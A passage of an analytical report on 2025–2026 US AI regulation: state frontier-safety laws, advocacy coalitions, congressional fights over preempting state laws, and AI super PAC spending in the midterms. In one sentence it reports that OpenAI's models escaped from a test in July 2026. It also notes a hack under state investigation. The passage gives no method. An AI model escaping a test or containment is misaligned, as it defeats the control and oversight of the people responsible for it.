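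OpenAI also faces scrutiny under existing rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company may have violated SB 53 by failing to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His department's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), adds that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

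The hack probably did more than any campaign to change OpenAI's public position in 2026, though the company had already endorsed the Illinois bill in the spring. Revanur attributes that earlier shift to employees who disliked the company's lobbying and to growing public anger about AI. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to endorse the bill, since it wanted the states to agree on one set of rules.

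### Encode's coalition

Encode found that student volunteers brought energy but seldom changed policy, so it began to work with people who already had a reason to care about AI. These included parents whose children had died after becoming attached to AI companions, conservatives worried about the family, actors and singers who feared that AI would copy their voices, and AI safety researchers.

These groups want different things. A singer in Nashville may care about voice cloning and have no view on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Revanur says that Encode has firm internal limits on what it will give up to keep its partners, and that trust built in one campaign carries over to the next. A bereaved mother can reach a legislator whom a researcher cannot. She is a constituent with a personal story, and experienced congressional staff say they give more weight to such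 people than to mass mail.

But Revanur's main example of the coalition's success is its resistance to attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. All the members shared an interest in this because each had a state law to protect or hoped for one. She says much less about what the parents and performers did for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In the accounts of those bills, Encode mostly negotiates text with Wiener's office, which is close to the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe.

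### Campaigns in Republican-led states

Early in 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted Republican-sponsored bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace what the groups did.

In Nebraska the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other to lobby for them, and together they had spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who a few days later introduced a bill the groups supported. Encode also commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill, then cited it in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee the two groups ran an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which publicised another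 favourable poll.

The conservative newspaper's main complaint was about who funded and ran this work. Encode has received money from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and several of its staff had worked for Democrats or left-leaning organisations. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. The Secure AI Project does not publish a list of its donors. Critics of the bills said that rigid safety plans would slow innovation and that companies would face different rules in different states.

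Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, told the newspaper that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties at every level of government. The Secure AI Project said that it was proud to support legislators from both parties and that much of the interest came from elected officials who approached it first. It also said that the public in every state where it works overwhelmingly supports "responsible guardrails on AI".

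The links are real, but they do not show that the groups bought or created the legislators' interest. Fiefia introduced the bill a few days after the donation. Legislators rarely write bills that quickly, so Fiefia had probably settled on it before the money arrived. The gift still fits the usual pattern of groups supporting their allies. Tennesseans for AI Safety comes closer to astroturfing. Its name suggests that local people started it, but its organisers were based in Washington and San Francisco. How misleading this was depends on how openly the group named its backers and how many Tennesseans took part.

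The polls should also be read with caution, because the organisation that paid for them used the results in its campaign. The rival polls on SB 1047 show how much a sponsor's description of the bill can change the result. In Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment, by contrast, legislators received the results whether or not constituents favoured the proposal.

The campaigns in these states do follow one piece of advice that Heninger drew from the history of environmentalism, to find allies in both parties before either takes a fixed position. In Illinois, only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, also assesses this kind of law favourably and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

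### Did SB 1047 have to fail?

Revanur argues that the defeat of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. During the fight over the first bill, legislators learned about frontier AI, Encode built a working relationship with Wiener's office, and allies joined who could help again. The fight also got the attention of Newsom, who said the bill had "created its own weather system" and convened the experts whose recommendations became the core of SB 53.

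The link through the expert report is the easiest to verify. Newsom commissioned the report when he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 soon after it appeared. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no such report in 2025. But this shows that the campaign for SB 1047 helped, not that its defeat did. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier and no need for SB 53. Encode also has an interest in telling donors and volunteers that a lost campaign was worth the effort.

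CSIS offers a simpler explanation. Across the states it studied, the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. SB 53 could have passed because it was cheap to comply with, even if no stricter bill had failed first. By the time Newsom signed it, the European Union had also published a code of practice with many of the same requirements, so a developer that sold its models in Europe was already preparing similar documents. A modest transparency bill might have become law in 2024 if Wiener had proposed one, but nobody can test that.

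New York complicates both explanations. Its legislature approved a fairly strict bill in June 2025 even though no earlier bill had failed there, so a defeat is not always necessary. Hochul then signed it only after changing most of it to match a law California had already passed. Illinois copied both states and added audits with the support of two leading developers. The Illinois law fits Revanur's broader claim that each state law makes the next one easier. It also fits CSIS's point about industry, since the audit checks a company against a plan the company wrote.

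SB 1047's defeat also did not do the lasting damage that Heninger warns can follow when a flawed bill loses and unites its opponents. Congress took twelve years to pass a successor to cap and trade, but California passed a new AI law a year after the veto. Wiener needed only the support of a Democratic legislature and a governor who had said in his veto message that he wanted some kind of regulation, whereas the climate campaigners had needed sixty senators. The campaign for SB 1047 most likely brought SB 53 about sooner by pushing Newsom to say what he would accept, and the companies' objections explain much of what SB 53 leaves out.

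The influence of constituent opinion is harder to see in these campaigns. Legislators in all three states approved the bills by comfortable margins, and in California and New York the governor decided how strict the law would be. Polls may have reassured Newsom and Hochul that signing was politically safe, but they gave neither governor much reason to insist on audits or a kill switch, because few voters would have known they were gone.

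## The fight in Congress over blocking state AI laws

While California, New York and Illinois were writing AI safety laws, the White House, many congressional Republicans and much of the technology industry were trying to stop states from regulating AI. They sought preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Some federal laws set a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. Others bar states from being stricter than Congress. The proposal that the House passed in 2025 went further, because it would have blocked state rules on AI without creating federal ones. By December 2026 Congress had enacted neither that proposal nor any later version.

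### The case for one national rule

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). A company selling the same product in every state would have to follow all that passed, and could face different definitions, deadlines and penalties in each state. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the 2025 effort in the Senate, argued that state rules would hold back the market, and President Trump said they would let China catch up.

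Supporters have a better argument based on interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, and cannot easily build a different one for Californians. California's rules therefore affect customers in Texas, who cannot vote in California. The dangers these laws address, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, also cross state lines.

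Some people who want strict rules accept part of this argument. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, described how the federal government had improvised a response to a frontier AI company in 2026, using powers not designed for such systems. It wanted Congress to pass a proper law instead, and thought narrow preemption could be part of the deal.

Opponents deny that state AI laws form much of a patchwork. In a letter published in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), they wrote that states had passed very few regulatory laws and had deliberately matched them to one another. They also point out that Congress never acted on privacy or social media, so states may wait a long time for it to act on AI.

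For frontier models, the opponents are mostly right. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company can obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. State laws on matters such as hiring software and chatbots probably differ more, but they mostly govern how people use AI within a state, which weakens the interstate argument for overriding them. And that argument supports a national standard, which the 2025 proposals did not contain.

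### A quarter of Washington's lobbyists

*Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The count included anyone whose disclosure forms, filed with the House, mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once during the year. Nine in ten of the 3,570 had mentioned AI itself.

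Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist once for every AI client they had. By this count, there were 6,110 pairings of lobbyist and client in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of them, more than four times as many as unions, universities and advocacy groups combined. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

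These figures show how many people lobbied on AI policy, but not how many lobbied for preemption. A hospital's lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as someone who spent the whole year trying to block state laws. The search also missed lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. Public Citizen, which was itself campaigning against preemption, blamed the surge in lobbyists for the lack of federal AI regulation. The counts cannot establish that, since Congress had regulated AI very little before the surge. The companies had more lobbyists than their opponents but still did not get preemption, which fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about money and success.

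### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill would have failed if one supporter had voted no instead. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

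The budget bill suited supporters of the moratorium because it went through budget reconciliation, so Democrats could not filibuster it. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for states to receive certain federal broadband money.

Opponents worked largely through state officials, many of them Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May. In June, 260 state legislators, at least one from every state, signed an open letter. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 were Republicans, 129 Democrats and one an independent. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, led the letter with Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. Trump had praised Guffey a month earlier for supporting a federal law against intimate deepfakes. At the end of June, 17 Republican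 governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Transparency Coalition and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, helped to organise the legislators' letter. It was a grasstops campaign on an unusually large scale rather than astroturf, because the legislators signed in their own names and had a strong reason to object to losing their powers. A Republican senator can ignore a liberal advocacy group more easily than he can ignore the governor of his own state, or a state legislator who might one day run against him.

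The legislators wrote that constituents were telling them about online harms and the effects of AI on their communities. This evidence of constituent opinion is second-hand, and it comes from people who wanted to keep their power to act on those concerns. Demand Progress, an advocacy nonprofit that recruits petition signers online, also campaigned against the moratorium. Congressional staff say they discount mass messages, so petitions probably influenced Republican senators less than the governors did.

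### Blackburn and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the change of position that mattered most. In 2024 her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices, and in May 2025 she objected that a moratorium would block such state protections. On 29 June she nevertheless agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' voices, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents, including child-safety groups, warned that companies could use this condition to challenge almost any state law. A day later Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying it was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, and moved to strike the whole provision.

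The timing is good evidence that the groups influenced Blackburn, because she had already made a deal with Cruz and then cited objections like theirs when she changed her mind. But she had other reasons to side with the states. About five weeks later, she announced she was running for governor of Tennessee.

In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Not all 99 had opposed the moratorium earlier. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, it was almost certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators who might have accepted it the day before had nothing to gain by voting publicly for the losing side.

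Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who often attacks technology companies, had opposed the moratorium for weeks, so he did not switch. Few other Republicans explained their votes in detail. Blackburn is therefore the only senator whose reversal can be traced with much confidence, and nobody can say how many others the letters persuaded.

### The defence bill

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day.

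The groups that had fought the moratorium were still in contact and responded within two days. On 19 November more than 250 organisations sent Congress a letter coordinated by Demand Progress. Demand Progress's *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists the software company Mozilla, SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth among the signatories. The letter was mostly about children, consumers and civil rights, and mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons at the end of a list of harms, so an organisation could sign it without having a view on catastrophic risk.

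Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defence. He also noticed that neither the Senate majority leader nor the Speaker of the House was promoting it. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the ban "a poison pill".

On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described this as a failure for a powerful coalition of technology companies, which had the support of the White House's AI chief. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Hawley immediately replied to Scalise that the ban was "a terrible provision and should remain OUT". StateScoop reported that the final text came out the following Sunday without the ban.

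In a statement published by Chris MacKenzie, ARI credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions with getting the ban dropped. The coalition had certainly made the ban more controversial, but Scalise gave a plausible procedural reason for dropping it. The defence bill needed sixty votes in the Senate, and party leaders rarely want to endanger it over something else. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) noted that the ban also came with no federal rules, so Democrats would have got nothing in return for supporting it.

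### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot override state law by executive order alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

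Interest groups had little constituent pressure to apply because no legislator had to vote on the order, so they made legal arguments instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the arguments one group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made over the next year. Within days of the order, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would already override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power either.

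The order did not stop states from legislating. In June 2026 ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings, and Illinois enacted its audit law the next month. Colorado is a partial exception. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on notice to consumers. The lawsuits may have sped up that change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

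### Trahan and Obernolte

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted to pass preemption as an ordinary law. That would take sixty votes in the Senate, so he needed Democratic votes and had to offer federal safety rules in exchange. He spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to negotiate. Because Trahan had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, her support was valuable to him, and her decision to negotiate alarmed her former allies.

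Opponents began pressing her before there was a text. On 21 May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other organisations, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the American Federation of Teachers, sent her a letter asking her to withdraw from the talks. They praised her record on children's safety and warned that a deal would "irrevocably mar" it. They also invoked the parents, workers and students of her district but gave no evidence of their views. Only one of the 47 organisations had Massachusetts in its name. In early June ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state laws.

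Trahan and Obernolte published their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, with four other supporters, two from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The draft would probably not have blocked a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography that the groups' letter had listed as at risk. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal requirements for safety plans, incident reports and outside audits.

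Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican who also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that the audits would expose trade secrets. The companies had wanted to escape state rules, but some disliked the federal rules that Trahan had obtained in return.

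On 16 June, Congress received a letter against the preemption from 203 state legislators, of whom 104 were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One of them, Massachusetts state senator Michael Moore, warned Trahan that her plan could weaken the state's consumer protections. Two days later, Demand Progress published its letter from more than 130 groups. House Democrats were also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading fellow Democrat had undercut Trahan's draft.

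Trahan had told reporters on 9 June that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). In late July she and Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers involving outside audits, incident reporting, or openness about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection.

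The federal rules also went further than any state's. The largest developers would have to give licensed outside assessors continuing access to their safety work. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 90 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and renew the suspension if the danger continued.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says that she and Obernolte rewrote the bill in response to the group's criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had asked Trahan to abandon the talks, called the new version "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They’re Saying*, her office's collection of favourable comments.

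Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the preemption would take effect immediately, while the new system of outside assessors would take years to build. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, so states would lose fewer powers, but permanently.

The groups' influence is easier to see here than in the votes of 2025, because they objected to particular clauses and the sponsors then changed them. But Trahan's office had reason to present her as a good listener, and negotiators often publish a first draft that leaves room for concessions. OpenAI's models also escaped from a test that July, which made strong federal powers easier to defend. That incident does not explain, however, why the sponsors narrowed the preemption, the change the groups had demanded most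 loudly.

### How much the campaigns mattered

It is easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one, so opponents of preemption began with an advantage, though its size depended on the bill. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025 and would have needed seven Democrats to pass an ordinary bill blocking state laws. A united Democratic party could have stopped such a bill on its own.

The budget bill, by contrast, could not be filibustered, and the House had already passed it with the moratorium included. The moratorium would have stayed in unless 51 senators voted to remove it, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. This is the case where advocacy most plausibly changed the result, because Blackburn had agreed to a version of the moratorium and then turned against it after the groups objected.

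Even so, Republicans were already split. Many believe that states should govern themselves, and several disliked technology companies more than they disliked regulation. Governors and attorneys general would probably have defended their own powers without help from Encode or ARI. The groups helped by getting officials from both parties to speak together at the right moment, which made it hard to describe opposition to the moratorium as a Democratic cause.

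The need for sixty votes and the lack of anything to offer Democrats may be enough to explain the outcome on the defence bill. The FRONTIER Act also ran short of time. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Campaigners can claim part of the credit for that delay, but most bills die this way even without a campaign against them.

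None of this tested whether the same coalition could pass a law. Musicians, conservative governors, teachers' unions and AI safety researchers could all oppose a ban on state laws while disagreeing about what those laws should require. The coalition began to divide when Trahan offered a bill with strong safety rules and narrow preemption. Encode cautiously welcomed the bill, while ARI stressed what was still wrong with it.

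### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of her bill that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This is close to what the 47 organisations had asked for in their May letter, a federal baseline that left stricter state laws alone. The election probably contributed to the proposal at least as much as the letter did, since Trahan will no longer need a Republican majority to bring her bill to the floor.

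A floor would bring its own disputes. Suppose a state required companies to report incidents within 24 hours but did not require audits, while federal law required audits and allowed 72 hours for reporting. Someone would have to judge whether the state law was more protective, either as a whole or rule by rule. Companies that want one national standard would also gain much less from a floor than from the June draft.

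Supporters of regulation now face the difficulty of passing a bill. Republicans can still filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves states free to go further. Meanwhile, state laws will remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Trahan's bipartisan bill may also have to compete with her own party's framework, which Axios expected a Democratic House to start from instead.

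In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but noted that AI had rarely been the main issue in the campaign.

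## AI super PACs and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

While Congress argued over state AI laws, two networks of super PACs tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and opposed overriding state laws unless such safeguards were in place. Together with some smaller groups, they spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which takes the figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White.

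### Leading the Future and Public First

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission.

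Two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First a few months later to oppose it (Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not name its donors, but in February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving the nonprofit $20 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

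The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports, after Governor Hochul weakened it. Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed comprehensive rules, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". They mainly disagree about how much Congress should require of developers before it overrides state laws.

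Both networks announced much more money than appears in election filings. By July they said they had raised over $200 million between them. But in mid-August Tech Influence Watch had counted only $107 million for all AI-focused PACs (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). Most of the gap probably comes from affiliated nonprofits, which do not have to report their donors to election regulators. For example, the total of more than $140 million that Leading the Future announced in April included its affiliated groups (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

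### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, according to The Argument. All three lost. Fairshake also gave money to friendly candidates in both parties, and Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

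The organisers of the 1970 Dirty Dozen list campaigned openly on the environment, but Fairshake's advertisements avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024). American Mission did much the same for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Its advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and supported technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 on the advertisement (Texas Tribune, 2026).

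Legislators who watch Fairshake learn that opposing crypto could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising on whatever subject works best in their district, but they learn nothing about their constituents. The threat can therefore work even for a cause with little public support, which is the kind Kollman expected to gain least from outside lobbying.

Even a rich super PAC can afford only a few large attacks, so an ordinary member who votes for an AI safety bill runs little risk, while the bill's sponsor runs much more. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Leading the Future was telling politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. He said Public First was promising to support anyone who did.

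### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Both networks tested this message on Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the safe Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future attacked him, and Public First defended him.

Unlike Fairshake, Leading the Future sometimes campaigned on the issue it cared about, attacking Bores over AI regulation. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The advertisements, leaflets and texts from both sides seemed mainly to make Bores better known in a crowded field.

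Published totals for the race range from $15 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they count different groups:

| Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic, before primary day | Michigan Public |
| $21.3 million | The two networks, from federal election records | Sledge |
| About $23 million | $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First | Sataua |
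| About $27 million | $8 million from Leading the Future and $19 million from all the super PACs that favour regulation | Rogelberg |
| Over $40 million | All outside spending, including groups unconnected with AI | Sataua |

If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, $2 million less than Sataua reports. The difference may come from how Sledge and Sataua each counted spending by allied groups. One such group, You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent nearly $2 million for Bores before primary day. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support another candidate, Micah Lasher, which probably explains much of the gap between $27 million and $40 million. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters in the AI fight outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

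On 23 June Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" and pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the backlash against Leading the Future had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of the seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He also noticed that Leading the Future had not celebrated Bores's defeat. Asked about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Kovacevich thought both sides had failed, because Leading the Future had not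 kept a supporter of regulation out of Congress and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of regulation.

Calvin's explanation is possible, but it leaves out the larger sum that Bores's allies spent supporting him. Lasher was also the favourite, so Bores might have lost without any attacks. The result also does not show that Democrats in Manhattan rejected AI safety laws, because both of the top two candidates supported them. A legislator elsewhere could conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law attracts $8 million in attacks, or that it attracts twice as much in support.

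### Safe seats and a Democratic wave

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores's race, but were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Stan puts its final general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

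Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks also had an older reason to be cautious. A group that will need both parties' votes next year risks making enemies if it helps one of them win the majority. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Super PACs can report impressive records by spending on safe seats. In most races the AI super PACs supported the incumbent, as Kovacevich told Rogelberg, and incumbents usually win. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. But in the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to the reporter Matt Brown (2026) in *AI and Crypto spent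 nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows how much Fairshake's win rate depended on its choice of races. After the midterms, Fairshake's spokesman said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White found that they had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 per cent. Sherrod Brown, Fairshake's most famous target, also won in Ohio and returned to the Senate, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. Legislators therefore have less reason to fear Fairshake's model, which Leading the Future copied.

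Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a super PAC that favours data centres supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts their spending at nearly $4.1 million, while Sataua puts it at $4.8 million. Some of that money helped Graham win her primary. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

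Andrews turned AI money into a liability for the candidate who received it, and the nickname may well have hurt Graham. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night. They took Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent less than $200,000 each for the Republicans, so Graham could have lost without the industry's help or Andrews's nickname. The results of seven races that Sataua and White describe also depended more on party than on which AI network was involved:

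| Race | AI network's spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied PAC, $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future, $260,000 for the Democrat; Public First, $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
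| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $274,000 for the Republican | Republican |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here, and Public First's side won two of its four. Democrats won six of the seven races, and in Nebraska the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Some of the spending came during the primaries, so not all of it was meant to win in November.

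Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the Republicans it supported in Florida and Alabama also lost. White writes that the crypto and AI industries did not describe the election as a defeat. The results don't support either account very well. They show that AI money could not protect Republicans from a bad year for their party, but they don't show how those candidates would have done without it.

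Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers further but inconclusive evidence that AI hurt Republicans. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But boosters may have been common among Republicans in close races. If 80 per cent of them were boosters, 12 of 15 losers would be boosters on average, even if no voter cared about AI. To find an effect, Newsweek would have had to compare the losers with Republicans who won in similar districts.

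### Data centres on the ballot

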